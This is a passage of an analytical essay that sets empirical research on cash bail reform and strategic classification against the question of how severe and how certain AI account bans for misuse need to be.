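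Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to stay under, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution to the problem" because information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that collected credit scores from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system.

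Ghalme and colleagues measured how much an institution reduces its own accuracy by keeping its classifier secret. They used 20,222 records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, to simulate applicants who adjusted details such as their available credit. Some applicants knew the classifier, while others had to guess it from a sample of past decisions. Hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

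Much of the harm fell on qualified applicants. A classifier designed to withstand gaming has a higher threshold, so even qualified applicants have to change something to pass, and when they don't know the rule they often change the wrong thing. When applicants had few past decisions to learn from, about half of the qualified ones who would have succeeded under an open rule failed under the secret one. One simulated borrower would have got a loan with her real details, but she changed them and was refused.

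Most chatbot users stay far from any misuse threshold without trying, so unlike the borrower, they don't need to know where it is. The closest parallel to the borrower is someone whose legitimate work looks suspicious. A biologist asking about pathogens, for example, may rephrase an innocent question in a way that makes it look worse.

Rules also change, and people may keep responding to the old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current classifier and go by a weighted average of earlier ones. The weight on each older classifier shrinks by a factor γ (gamma), so a γ close to 1 means a long memory. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of different starting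 points that people can disguise as the same thing. Both multipliers are worst-case bounds, so they don't estimate the effect of secrecy on a typical service.

An institution can disclose part of its rule instead of keeping it secret or publishing it in full. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), people have beliefs about which rule is in force, and the institution can narrow those beliefs with true but incomplete information. For example, a technology firm might tell job candidates that it will ask about binary trees without revealing the questions. In another example, an unqualified person can pass as qualified by giving up something worth three quarters as much as acceptance. This is worthwhile for someone who is sure the disguise will work, but not for someone who gives it only an even chance.

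Cohen and colleagues prove that such partial disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than publishing the whole rule. AI companies already do something similar when they publish lists of prohibited uses but not the flag counts. On this argument, honest users learn from the list what to avoid, while misusers can't be sure a disguise will work because they lack the details. But the result depends on what people believed beforehand, which nobody has measured for AI users.

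Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to divide ten hours between parts of an imaginary college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart accurately showed how much each part counted. When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 participants found the best plan, but only 6 of 48 did when the parts counted unequally. People tended to spend too little time on the most important part. With four unequal parts, 18 of 24 wasted time on the least important one.

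The experiment had no penalty, so it isn't direct evidence about deterrence. But it weakens the assumption that people respond correctly to a rule once they have seen it, and the rule these participants saw was much simpler than any misuse classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can also leave the institution worse off than skilled gaming would, if they mostly keep qualified people from passing.

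People may also misjudge the stakes. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) build a model of classification on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices in which people care more about a loss than an equal gain and give small probabilities too much weight. Since a ban takes away something the user already has, and is unlikely for many users, both tendencies could make it more frightening than the formula implies. But fear doesn't always lead to compliance. In the model, some people give up on gaming the classifier because they give the effort too much weight, while others fear rejection so much that they disguise themselves more than they need to.

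### From the formula to an account ban

None of these papers studies bans from AI services. The table shows one way to translate the formula, and every entry in the last column is an inference.

| Symbol | In the model | For an AI account ban |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of complying | What a user gives up by not misusing the service, such as the profit from a scam. Negative for users with no wish to misuse it |
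| r | Stakes | Value of keeping the account, minus the value of what the user can do after losing it |
| TPR | Chance that a complier gets the reward | Chance that an honest user keeps the account |
| FPR | Chance that a rule-breaker gets the reward | Chance that a misuser keeps the account |
| TPR − FPR | Detection gap | How much more likely a misuser is to lose the account than an honest user |
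| F | Distribution of costs | How many users are strongly tempted, slightly tempted or not tempted at all |
| κ | Cost of cheating relative to complying | Effort of disguising prompts or spreading them over several accounts, relative to the cost of giving up the misuse |

The formula fits bans better than it fits risk scores in one respect. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, limit this kind of model to conduct that people can still change, such as paying taxes, and exclude fixed facts, such as past crimes. Risk scores rest largely on fixed facts, but a defendant can still decide whether to come to court, and an AI user can decide what to type next.

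The distribution of costs must be very different on an AI service, however. In the example, only 16 percent of people comply without an incentive, while nearly everyone on an AI service probably does. A criminal group that earns a lot from misuse may give up far more by complying than it would lose from any ban. The size of the penalty would then affect only the people in between. Nobody has counted this group, which might include curious teenagers or marketers tempted to send spam.

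The stakes also differ between users who receive the same ban. A developer whose business depends on an account loses far more than someone with a free account. Penn and Patty show that when complying is consistently more burdensome for one group than another, equal stakes cannot produce equal compliance. The problem may be worse for an AI company if the users most determined to misuse its product also have the least to lose from a ban.

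The detection gap on an AI service depends on how many prompts each user sends, because every prompt is another chance to be flagged. Suppose a company bans an account after one flag, and its classifier flags 5 percent of prohibited prompts and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. Someone who sends 20 prohibited prompts has a 64 percent chance of a ban, and so does an honest user who sends about a thousand innocent prompts. There is almost no gap between these two users, even though the classifier is fifty times as likely to flag a prohibited prompt as an innocent one. Requiring several flags or a human review before a ban would help, and both companies describe such steps.

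The gap is much wider in court because an absence is obvious and defendants who attend rarely forfeit bail by mistake. If the gap is close to 1, stakes of about 1.2 produce the 91 percent compliance that required stakes of 4 in the example. A change in money bail could therefore affect behaviour more than an equal change in what an AI user stands to lose.

Even with a wide gap, the formula doesn't imply that ending money bail must cause many more missed hearings. Other penalties for missing court remain, so the reform lowers the stakes without eliminating them. If the stakes fall from the equivalent of 8 to 4 in the first table, attendance drops by 9 percentage points, compared with 34 points for a fall from 4 to 2.

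## The view that lower stakes cost little

Supporters of bail reform argue that most defendants will return to court whether or not they have money at risk. Most reforms are a poor test of this argument because they also release people from jail. If more defendants then miss court or commit crimes, the cause could be that they have less money at risk or that they are no longer locked up. A reform in Philadelphia is a better test because it reduced the money defendants had at risk while leaving about as many people in jail as before.

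### Philadelphia stops asking for cash bail

On 21 February 2018, Larry Krasner, Philadelphia's newly elected district attorney, announced that his office would no longer ask for money bail when a defendant's most serious charge was one of 25 offences. The list included drug possession, drink-driving and burglary with nobody present, and covered about two thirds of the city's cases.

Krasner couldn't order anyone's release, because a bail magistrate set the terms at a video hearing that lasted a minute or two and the prosecutor's representative could only make a request. To leave jail on secured bail, a defendant paid a deposit of 10 percent. Defendants who met all their conditions got back 70 percent of the deposit, while those who missed court lost it and owed the rest of the bail. On bail of $5,000, a defendant who complied lost $150 and one who missed court was liable for the full $5,000,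 so the financial stakes were $4,850.

Ouss and Stevenson (2023), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare eligible offences with ineligible ones. Their data were court records of 22,589 cases from the six months before the announcement and the five months after it. They left out marijuana possession, prostitution and shoplifting because Krasner's office had changed how it charged these offences six days before the announcement.

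| Outcome | Eligible cases before the reform | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 51% | +11 points | +6.9 to +15 |
| At least three nights in jail | 17% | +0.7 points | −2.4 to +3.8 |
| Missed at least one court date | 25% | −0.8 points | −3.0 to +1.3 |
| New charge within six months | 17% | −1.9 points | −4.0 to +0.2 |

Release on recognizance rose by 22 percent from its earlier level, but detention hardly changed. Most of the people who benefited would have been released anyway, after paying a deposit of $500 or less, agreeing to supervision or accepting unsecured bail. Magistrates used all three of these conditions less often, while bail above $5,000 stayed about as common as before. Changes in detention therefore can't explain the results for missed court dates and new charges.

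Prosecutors who disliked the policy could have undermined it by charging a more serious offence to keep a case off the list. Ouss and Stevenson checked this by comparing the police description of each arrest with the charge prosecutors chose. Upcharging rose by 0.6 percentage points (standard error 0.5), well within what chance could produce. They also found no significant change in arrests or in the share of cases prosecutors declined.

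The researchers also repeated the analysis for 2,000 randomly chosen dates between 2013 and 2016, when there was no such reform. None of these dates showed a jump in release on recognizance like the one after the actual reform. The changes in missed court dates and new charges after the reform were no larger than those around the random dates.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

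The estimates average over all eligible defendants, but the reform changed the terms for only about 11 in every 100, which dilutes any effect on those 11. Ouss and Stevenson can rule out a rise in missed court dates of more than about 0.9 percentage points across all eligible defendants. If a rise of that size came entirely from the defendants whose terms changed, it would be a rise of about 8 points among them.

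Their own calculation for the affected group gives an upper limit of about 9 points, or about 4 when they account for one magistrate who responded much more strongly than the others. Since only a quarter of eligible defendants missed a date before the reform, even 4 points would matter to a court.

Ouss and Stevenson get a much lower limit, 1.4 points, from offences for which magistrates had often set cash bail and rarely ordered supervision. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because the central estimate for the same group is that release on recognizance *reduced* missed dates by 19 points, with a standard error of 10. Only 20 percent of these defendants had missed a date before the reform, so a 19-point drop would mean that the reform eliminated nearly all absences among the people it affected. The estimate is probably too low by chance, and if so, the upper limit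 is too low as well.

One robustness check is also less reassuring. Ouss and Stevenson drop the comparison group, use only eligible cases within about eight weeks of the announcement, and estimate that new charges rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3. This estimate is imprecise, and the main design is better at removing seasonal changes in crime. Together, the results make a large deterrent effect of low cash bail unlikely, but they do not rule out an effect of a few points.

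### Lenient and strict magistrates

About 30 percent of eligible defendants still received money bail after the reform. Magistrates could choose whom to release without bail, so they may have picked the people least likely to need it. If so, releasing those remaining defendants without bail could have worse results.

Ouss and Stevenson tested this with the magistrates' rotating shifts, which assign defendants almost at random. Magistrates who were already lenient should have been the first to run out of safe defendants to release, so any harm from further leniency should show up in their cases. The table orders the six magistrates by their leniency before the reform, strictest first. Changes are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

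| Magistrate | Released on recognizance before | Change in release on recognizance | Change in missed dates | Change in new charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | +30 | −3.3 (2.9) | −1.0 (2.6) |
| 2 | 45% | +2 | −1.4 (2.7) | +0.7 (2.5) |
| 3 | 49% | +9 | +1.6 (2.6) | +3.4 (2.4) |
| 4 | 54% | +12 | +2.0 (2.5) | −7.3 (2.3) |
| 5 | 60% | +11 | −1.8 (2.7) | −3.9 (2.5) |
| 6 | 62% | +6 | −1.5 (2.8) | −7.1 (2.6) |

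Magistrates 5 and 6 became even more lenient, almost entirely by setting less cash bail, and missed court dates did not rise detectably. Magistrate 1 changed the most, and missed dates didn't rise detectably there either. Magistrate 1's row is probably the most useful because the change affected 30 of every 100 defendants, so unaffected defendants dilute any effect much less.

The other rows show how noisy the figures are. New charges fell by 7.1 points among Magistrate 6's defendants, but only about 6 in 100 of them gained release on recognizance, so the reform could not have produced the whole fall even if it had stopped every one of those people from offending. Ouss and Stevenson acknowledge that the errors for single magistrates are often too large for firm conclusions. Their results held when they looked only at felonies, for which release on recognizance doubled from 17 to 34 percent.

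### Why the money may have added so little

Ouss and Stevenson suggest three explanations, and each may be true of different defendants.

Some people comply simply because a court has told them to. In the compliance formula, their cost of complying is below zero.

Other defendants do need a reason to attend, but the warrant and possible charges for missing court already give them one. A judge can also cite the absence later as grounds for detention. For someone who already faces arrest, the threat of a debt may add little incentive. Philadelphia kept its warrants, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a court removed every penalty for absence.

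The remaining explanation is that some defendants miss court without deciding to. Many are poor, and some are ill or addicted, which makes it hard to keep track of dates. A person who has forgotten a hearing doesn't weigh the penalty for missing it, so a larger penalty can't make them attend.

Ouss and Stevenson doubt that the sums were too small to matter, because secured bail below $5,000 averaged $3,750 and three quarters of eligible defendants were poor enough to qualify for a public defender. Defendants may also have doubted that the court would collect the debt, although Philadelphia has at times hired collection agencies. If they did, they believed they had less than $4,850 at stake, and the study is weaker evidence about threats that people believe.

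The first two explanations are compatible with the theory that behaviour depends on the stakes. They imply only that few people were near the cutoff when the stakes changed. Forgetfulness is a bigger problem for the theory, because it means that some people never make the comparison in the formula.

### Reminders and forgotten hearings

There is good evidence that forgetfulness and confusion cause many missed court dates. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, reports two field studies of people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as drinking in public or trespassing in a park. These people don't post bail, but about 40 percent used to miss court, and the court then issued a warrant.

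The old summons form put the court date near the bottom, below the person's height and hair colour, and mentioned the warrant only on the back. The researchers helped the city design a new form with the date and place at the top and the warrant in bold type on the front. Police officers switched to the new form at different times, often when they had used up a pad of old ones. Fishbane and colleagues compared the last people to get an old form from an officer with the first to get a new one, and found that the share who missed their court date fell from 47 to 40.8 percent.

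In the other study, 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number were randomly assigned to receive no texts or three texts in the week before their hearing.

| Text messages | Reduction in missed dates, from 37.9% |
|---|---|
| Date and place, with prompts to plan the trip | 6.0 points |
| Date and place, with a warning about the warrant | 8.9 points |
| Both | 9.9 points |

The planning texts prevented about one missed court date in six without mentioning a penalty, which supports the forgetfulness explanation. The texts that mentioned the warrant reduced absences more, so the threat seems to matter too, once people know about it. The old form often failed to make the threat clear. In a separate experiment with 725 New Yorkers, only 41 percent of those shown the old form could recall soon afterwards that the penalty was a warrant, compared with 52 percent of those shown the new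 one.

These results aren't unusual. *Using simple reminders to reduce failures to appear in court*, a review by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that nine of twelve such trials found that cheap reminders can improve attendance.

But about 30 percent of the people who got text reminders still missed court. Some may have had no transport or childcare, and others may have stayed away on purpose. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* describes a survey of people jailed for missing court in Kentucky and Utah. The most common reasons they gave were forgetting the date and not knowing about it, and people with more serious charges were more likely to say they had avoided court deliberately. People in jail for missing court have a reason to say they forgot, so the survey probably understates deliberate absence.

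### New Jersey and Harris County

Several places have gone further than Philadelphia, with reforms that affected many more people. But each reform also changed things other than the stakes, which makes the results harder to interpret.

In 2017 New Jersey largely replaced money bail with release decisions based on risk. This lowered the stakes for many defendants, but also changed which of them went to jail. APPR summarises a 2025 evaluation by Riley, Adhia and colleagues that used synthetic control to compare New Jersey with a weighted combination of 21 states without similar reforms. The researchers found no significant change in killings of women, including killings by partners, in the three years after the reform. This addresses a serious fear about releasing violent men. But such killings are rare, and most pretrial misconduct is far less serious, so we can infer little from this result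 about missed hearings or ordinary offences.

Harris County in Texas, which includes Houston, stopped using a fixed schedule of cash bail for most misdemeanours in 2019. A 2025 report from Duke University's Wilson Center, also summarised by APPR, compares the years before and after:

| Misdemeanour cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bond set | More than 85% | About 14% |
| Not jailed before trial | Less than 40% | About 90% |
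| Repeat arrests | About 23% | About 23% |

The share of people free before trial more than doubled, so one might have expected repeat arrests to rise just because more people had the opportunity to offend. The stable rate is encouraging for reformers, but a comparison group would make it stronger evidence, because crime and policing also changed during the pandemic. Between 2015 and 2023, dismissals also rose from 31 to 74 percent of cases and guilty pleas fell from 68 to 24 percent, so defendants after the reform had different prospects even apart from bail.

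### New York

New York's law, which took effect in January 2020, ended money bail and detention for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. It also let judges order supervised release in any case, expanded electronic monitoring, and required judges to consider what a defendant could afford. In July 2020 the state made bail available again for some charges and for some people with criminal histories.

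*Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State*, a 2025 evaluation by the Data Collaborative for Justice at John Jay College, has the longest follow-up. It compares people released without bail after July 2020 with similar people who had faced bail or detention before the reform. In New York City, among people whose charges no longer allowed bail, 57 percent were rearrested within 50 months, compared with 66 percent of the earlier group. For violent felonies, the rearrest rates were 20 percent and 25 percent. There was no difference in the rest of the state.

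Defendants can lose bail money only until their case ends, so financial incentives probably explain little of a difference that lasts four years. One possible cause is that the earlier group spent more time in jail. In a 2025 study by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, which APPR also summarises, people detained for more than a week had roughly 50 percent higher odds of missing court or being arrested than people held for a day or less. People can lose a job or a home because they are in jail, and the offences that follow may outweigh those prevented while they are inside.

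The comparison may also make the reform look better than it was. Before 2020, judges set bail for people they had some reason to worry about, while the later group includes people the same judges might have released anyway. Researchers can adjust for recorded facts such as past arrests, but not for everything a judge noticed in court.

*Examining the Impact of Eliminating Bail on Recidivism* (Koppel and Ropac, 2025) uses a difference-in-differences design for the suburbs and upstate New York, comparing charges that lost the option of bail with charges that kept it. The table shows the estimated changes in rearrest, in percentage points. "Before trial" means within six months or before the case ended, whichever came first. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

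| Group | Any rearrest before trial | Felony rearrest before trial | Any rearrest within two years | Felony rearrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1.8 | +1.1 | −2.0 | −2.7* |
| People with another case pending | +6.6* | +5.0* | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| People with no conviction or pending case | −1.7 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

The evidence is fairly solid that rearrest rose among people with pending cases, who made up 30 percent of those whose charges no longer allowed bail. The increase began before the pandemic disrupted the courts. The evidence that rearrest fell for most people is weaker. The fall among people with clean records could be chance in this study, although the 50-month evaluation also tends to find reductions for people without recent records. The significant fall in felony rearrests over two years is doubtful too, because the two groups of charges were already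 on different trends before the reform.

The rise among people with pending cases had disappeared after two years, which is roughly what one would expect if jail had only been postponing their offences. Before the reform, judges set bail or ordered detention for 54 percent of people with pending cases, compared with 38 percent of defendants overall. The reform therefore released a larger share of them, and some of the rise probably occurred because fewer of them were in jail, rather than because they were less deterred. Koppel and Ropac made no adjustment for time in jail because they wanted to measure the law's whole effect.

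The 50-month evaluation, however, found that rearrests tended to be higher among people with a recent criminal history, especially those recently arrested for a violent felony. For these people, the harm may continue after the case ends.

These rearrest studies can't show whether the law encouraged people who had never been arrested to commit crimes. Koppel and Ropac review two studies of crime rates, which also used synthetic control. One found no significant increases in New York City except in robbery. The other found that murder, larceny and car theft rose across the state, but not significantly more than in the comparison states.

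### Illinois

Illinois abolished money bail on 18 September 2023, through the Pretrial Fairness Act. The law also "severely restricted eligibility for pretrial detention" and made it harder for prosecutors to win detention hearings, as Olson, Stemen and colleagues note in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*. Their research centre at Loyola University Chicago has tracked the reform from the start.

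The Daily Herald reported that after a year, the failure-to-appear rate was slightly lower than the previous year's 25.1 percent. Among people charged with felonies for which judges could no longer order detention, the rate rose from 28.1 to 31 percent. Olson called the changes minimal. Reported crime was 11 percent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, but crime was also falling elsewhere, and Olson declined to credit the law.

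Another figure from Illinois seems much better, but it is a rate per court date rather than per person. Capitol News Illinois reported that judges in 75 counties had issued warrants for failure to appear in 5 percent of more than 28,000 court dates. A defendant with five dates and a 5 percent chance of missing each has a 23 percent chance of missing at least one, so the two figures may describe similar behaviour.

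The Chicago Reporter found in 2026 that the population of Cook County Jail fell by about 14 percent after the reform and then rose above its earlier level. Missed court dates since that rise would be a better test of the incentive than those from the first year, because fewer of them could be due to emptier jails. The test would still be imperfect, because judges now use different rules to decide whom to detain.

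### Evidence on the other side

An earlier change in Cook County produced the most awkward result for reformers. In 2017 its chief judge ordered that bail be affordable. A Loyola study found that the order, like the Philadelphia reform, did not greatly change how many people were released. Yet failure to appear among released felony defendants rose from 17 to 20 percent, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County. New criminal activity stayed at about 17 percent.

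The Philadelphia study could not rule out a three-point rise among people whose terms changed. The two results are compatible if low bail deters a few people from missing court and almost nobody from committing crimes. That would make sense, because a new arrest already carries heavy penalties. But other things may have changed in Cook County between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lower stakes caused the rise.

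Older research also favours money bail. Ouss and Stevenson cite a 2004 study in which Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok matched similar felony defendants and found that those released through bond companies missed fewer hearings than those released on their own recognizance. Bond companies also remind their clients of court dates, so some of the benefit may come from the reminders rather than the money. These companies are less common in Philadelphia than elsewhere, so ending money bail might do more harm in places that rely on them.

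Critics of the New York law say its average results hide differences. City Journal argued that defenders would cite the lower rearrest rate in New York City and overlook that the law had no effect in the rest of the state. The increase in rearrests among people with recent records is a stronger objection, since a small group can commit a large share of serious crimes. Reformers can answer that money bail handled this group poorly because it detained people based on what they could pay. That is a good argument for a different detention rule, but it doesn't show that releasing everyone is harmless.

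Ouss and Stevenson suggest that magistrates had more to fear from leniency than from severity, which could explain why they kept setting bail if it achieved so little. In Wisconsin, a man released on $1,000 bail drove into a parade and killed six people, and the court commissioner who had set the bail was taken off criminal cases. Nobody can point to a particular defendant who would have returned to court without bail, so a magistrate who demands it unnecessarily rarely faces criticism. If this is right, magistrates' continued use of bail is weak evidence that it works.

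### From missed hearings to misuse

None of these studies looked at AI users, so applying them to AI accounts is an inference. The idea that many people comply even when the stakes are lower probably carries over best. Most people who use a chatbot for homework or email don't want to plan a fraud, so a company could shorten its bans without tempting them to.

Forgetting explains some missed court dates, but it doesn't explain deliberate misuse of AI, such as a phishing campaign. But some users may break a rule they have never read, such as a limit on automated requests, and for them a clear warning may do more than a ban. The New York text messages suggest that the warning should name both the rule and the penalty. It would do little about deliberate misuse, which companies worry about most.

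The warrant matters even more, because defendants who missed court still faced arrest after Philadelphia removed the threat of a debt. Many banned users face no penalty beyond the ban, so cutting it from permanent to a week could remove most of what they stand to lose. The Philadelphia result is more relevant to users who also risk prosecution, provided they think the police might find them.

Averages across all users can also hide changes among the few who are most tempted to break the rules. In the earlier example, 100 of a service's 10,000 users break the rules. If a lighter penalty led another 50 to do so, misuse would rise by half, but the share of users who break the rules would rise only from 1 to 1.5 percent. The Philadelphia study could not have ruled out a change of half a percentage point. An AI company has enough users to detect a change that small, but it would have to look separately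 at the users most tempted to break the rules.

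## The view that penalties work when they are certain and hard to escape

A heavy penalty may have little effect if people expect to escape it. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a moderate punishment that is certain makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to avoid. Much of the later research supports this view. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters more crime than the severity of the punishment.

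A penalty can be uncertain even when detection is certain. A court always knows when a defendant misses a hearing, but it may never collect the penalty. It can keep $500 that he has already deposited, but if he only owes the $500, it has to find him and make him pay. Kentucky used both arrangements for minor charges until it began releasing many of these defendants with no money at stake.

### Kentucky's automatic release programme

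Kentucky's Administrative Release programme began in a few pilot counties in September 2013. Most of the state's 120 counties joined during 2016, and it became mandatory statewide in January 2017. A person qualified if the arrest was new, every charge was on a list of non-violent and non-sexual misdemeanours, and their combined PSA score was below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. About 21 percent of cases met all three conditions.

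Albright's example of someone who just fails to qualify is a person under 23 with one recent missed court date and a misdemeanour conviction that led to a jail sentence. The 24-year-old shoplifter described earlier would probably have scored lower and been released automatically, provided his old conviction had not led to a jail sentence.

Philadelphia's reform changed less than Kentucky's because magistrates could ignore the district attorney's wishes. In Kentucky, the pretrial officer released eligible people without calling a judge. Release on recognizance rose by about 50 percentage points there, compared with 11 in Philadelphia.

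Albright used about 137,000 cases from 99 counties, leaving out the early adopters because their eligibility rules were different. The table shows the difference-in-differences estimates for eligible defendants.

| Outcome | Before the programme | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Unsecured bail | about 47% | about −30 points |
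| Left jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | −42% |
| Missed court | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| Rearrested before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points |

The rate of missed court dates rose by nearly a third, and chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The rise in rearrests is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7. For each additional missed court date, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail.

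These estimates would be misleading if the programme had changed who counted as eligible, for example because police picked different charges or pretrial officers altered the scores. Albright found no sign of either, and judges did not become harsher towards ineligible defendants. The total number of arrests did not change detectably, so there is no sign that easier release encouraged people to commit minor offences in the first place.

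Kentucky kept the programme after the study period. KyPolicy (2020), which campaigns for bail reform, reports that the state's Supreme Court expanded it in April 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19. The group argues that court data from those months show no harm to public safety, but this is weak evidence because the pandemic changed so much else.

### Unsecured bail and money bail

The programme replaced two kinds of bail at once, and Albright separated their effects by comparing counties. Before the programme, judges in some counties usually demanded money for minor charges, while judges in others usually set unsecured bail.

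Suppose every eligible defendant in one county used to get money bail, and every eligible defendant in another got unsecured bail. The programme then releases all of them on recognizance. If missed court dates rise by 12 points in the first county and 4 in the second, those are the effects of removing each kind of bail. Real counties used a mixture, so Albright's preferred method compares all 99 and assumes that removing a given kind of bail has the same effect everywhere. A statistical test did not reject that assumption.

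The estimates below apply only to people whose bail the programme removed. The figures for unsecured bail are differences between the study's published coefficients.

| Bail removed | Left jail within a day | Missed court | Rearrested before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bail | +46.5 points | +12.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Unsecured bail | +12.0 points | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

Sparing 100 people money bail led about 12 more of them to miss court. With bail, some of those 12 would have attended to get their money back, and others would have been in jail and unable to skip court. Removing unsecured bail had a much smaller effect on missed court dates, which could be due to chance, but it let some people out sooner because they no longer had to wait for a judge.

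The two effects on missed court dates differ by 8.4 points, with a standard error of 5.4, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to 19 points. Money bail probably does more than unsecured bail to get people to court, but this study alone can't establish that. The estimate for rearrests is even less certain, because its statistical significance depends on the method used.

### Debts that courts rarely collect

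In principle, a defendant who misses court loses the same amount whether bail is secured or unsecured. Albright suggests that unsecured bail deters so little because defendants doubt they will ever have to pay. In an Oklahoma experiment on debt relief, people whose debts were left in place repaid less than 5 percent of what they owed the courts. After Milwaukee raised its court fees, it collected only 28 percent of the additional charges, and about half of that came from bail defendants had already posted.

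Suppose the collection rate for a $500 unsecured bail is 5 percent. A defendant who misses court then expects to lose $25, while one who posted $500 in cash expects to lose all of it. In the compliance formula, the detection gap is the same in both cases, but the stakes are twenty times higher under cash bail.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The collection figures come from other states and mostly concern fines and fees, and Albright infers what Kentucky defendants believed from how they behaved. A survey asking defendants whether they expected to pay would be a better test.

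The result also fits the view that people respond to how much they stand to lose, because a debt that nobody collects is a small penalty. Kentucky's programme did not test whether certainty matters in its own right, which would require comparing penalties with the same expected cost, such as a certain loss of $25 and a 5 percent chance of losing $500.

### How much was deterrence and how much was jail

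To see how much of the increase in missed court dates came from having fewer people in jail, Albright divided eligible defendants into groups:

- About 47 in every 100 would have been free before trial anyway, but now had no bail to lose. Any rise in their missed dates reflects weaker deterrence.
- About 7.6 in every 100 were free before trial only because of the programme. Any date they missed counts as lost incapacitation.
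- The programme made no difference to the terms of release for the rest, and the calculation assumes that they behaved as before.

Missed court dates rose by about 5 per 100 defendants in the raw figures, which gives the equation

0.47 × Y + 0.076 × X = 0.05.

Here X is the share of the newly freed group who missed court, and Y is the rise in missed dates among people who would have been free anyway. The data don't show which individuals would have stayed in jail without the programme, so nobody can measure X directly, and one equation is not enough to solve for both X and Y.

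If the newly freed people missed court at the same rate as those whom judges used to release on recognizance, X would be 10.5 percent. They would then account for 0.076 × 0.105, or 0.8 of the 5 extra missed dates, and deterrence would account for the other 4.2. Albright puts deterrence's share at about 80 percent in this case. If the newly freed missed court at more than three times the 10.5 percent rate, deterrence would explain about half.

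The 5-point figure is a simple before-and-after change, while the difference-in-differences estimate is only 3.3 points. Some of the rise therefore seems to have had causes other than the programme, but the equation counts that part as deterrence. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the 3.3-point rise and Albright's matching estimate that the programme freed 6 more people in every 100.

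| Share of newly freed people who missed court (X) | Deterrence's share, raw figures | Deterrence's share, adjusted figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 84% | 81% |
| 19.7% | 70% | 64% |
| 35% | 47% | 36% |
| 55% | 16% | 0% |

The second row uses Albright's estimate of how often people missed court, averaged over everyone released on recognizance because of the programme. The newly freed people were probably riskier than this average, because judges had set money bail for them and they had not paid it. But they would have had to miss court more than half the time for jail alone to explain the whole effect, so deterrence probably played a part. Its share could still be well below 80 percent.

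The calculation may also count some of jail's effect as deterrence. It treats everyone released before their case ended as free the whole time, though some spent days in jail waiting for bail money. Anyone brought from jail to an early hearing could not have missed it.

### Bounty hunters and other older evidence

Earlier studies of whether bail affects court attendance used less convincing methods. Ouss and Stevenson describe a 1981 study by Samuel Myers, which found that defendants in New York in 1971 were less likely to miss court when their bail was higher. This correlation doesn't show that higher bail caused the difference, because judges set bail partly by how risky a defendant seems, and people who can raise a large sum may have steadier lives than those who can't.

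Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, come closer to testing the effect of certainty, using records of felony defendants from large American counties between 1988 and 1996. If a bond company's client skips court, the company forfeits the bail unless it brings him back, usually within 90 to 180 days. It therefore has a strong reason to send a bounty hunter, who can legally enter the client's home without a warrant. Police have less time for such cases. Cincinnati, for example, once had more than 100,000 outstanding warrants for missed court dates, including 33 for one man.

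| Type of release | Missed court | Still missing after a year, among those who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizance | 26% | 32% |
| Part of the bail deposited, or unsecured bail | 21% | 33% |
| Full bail paid in cash | 20% | 40% |
| Bond company | 17% | 21% |

Judges choose who gets which kind of release, so these groups differ. Helland and Tabarrok therefore matched defendants on their charges, criminal records, age, sex and other factors. Bond company clients were 7.3 percentage points less likely to miss court than similar people released on their own recognizance. If they did miss court, they were 17 percentage points less likely to still be missing a year later.

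Clients know that a company will probably come after them if they miss court, and this may be why more of them turn up. But reminders from the company may also help, and the company often gets a relative to guarantee the bail, so if a client disappears, his mother could lose her house. The study can't separate fear of capture from these other possible causes.

After matching, there was no clear difference in how often bond company clients and people who paid their full bail in cash missed court, even though the companies were far better at finding people who ran. If pursuit were the main deterrent, the companies' clients should have missed court less often. People who paid cash seem to have attended about as reliably because the court already had their money. This fits the idea that a penalty has to be hard to escape, but it doesn't show whether capture or forfeiture deters more.

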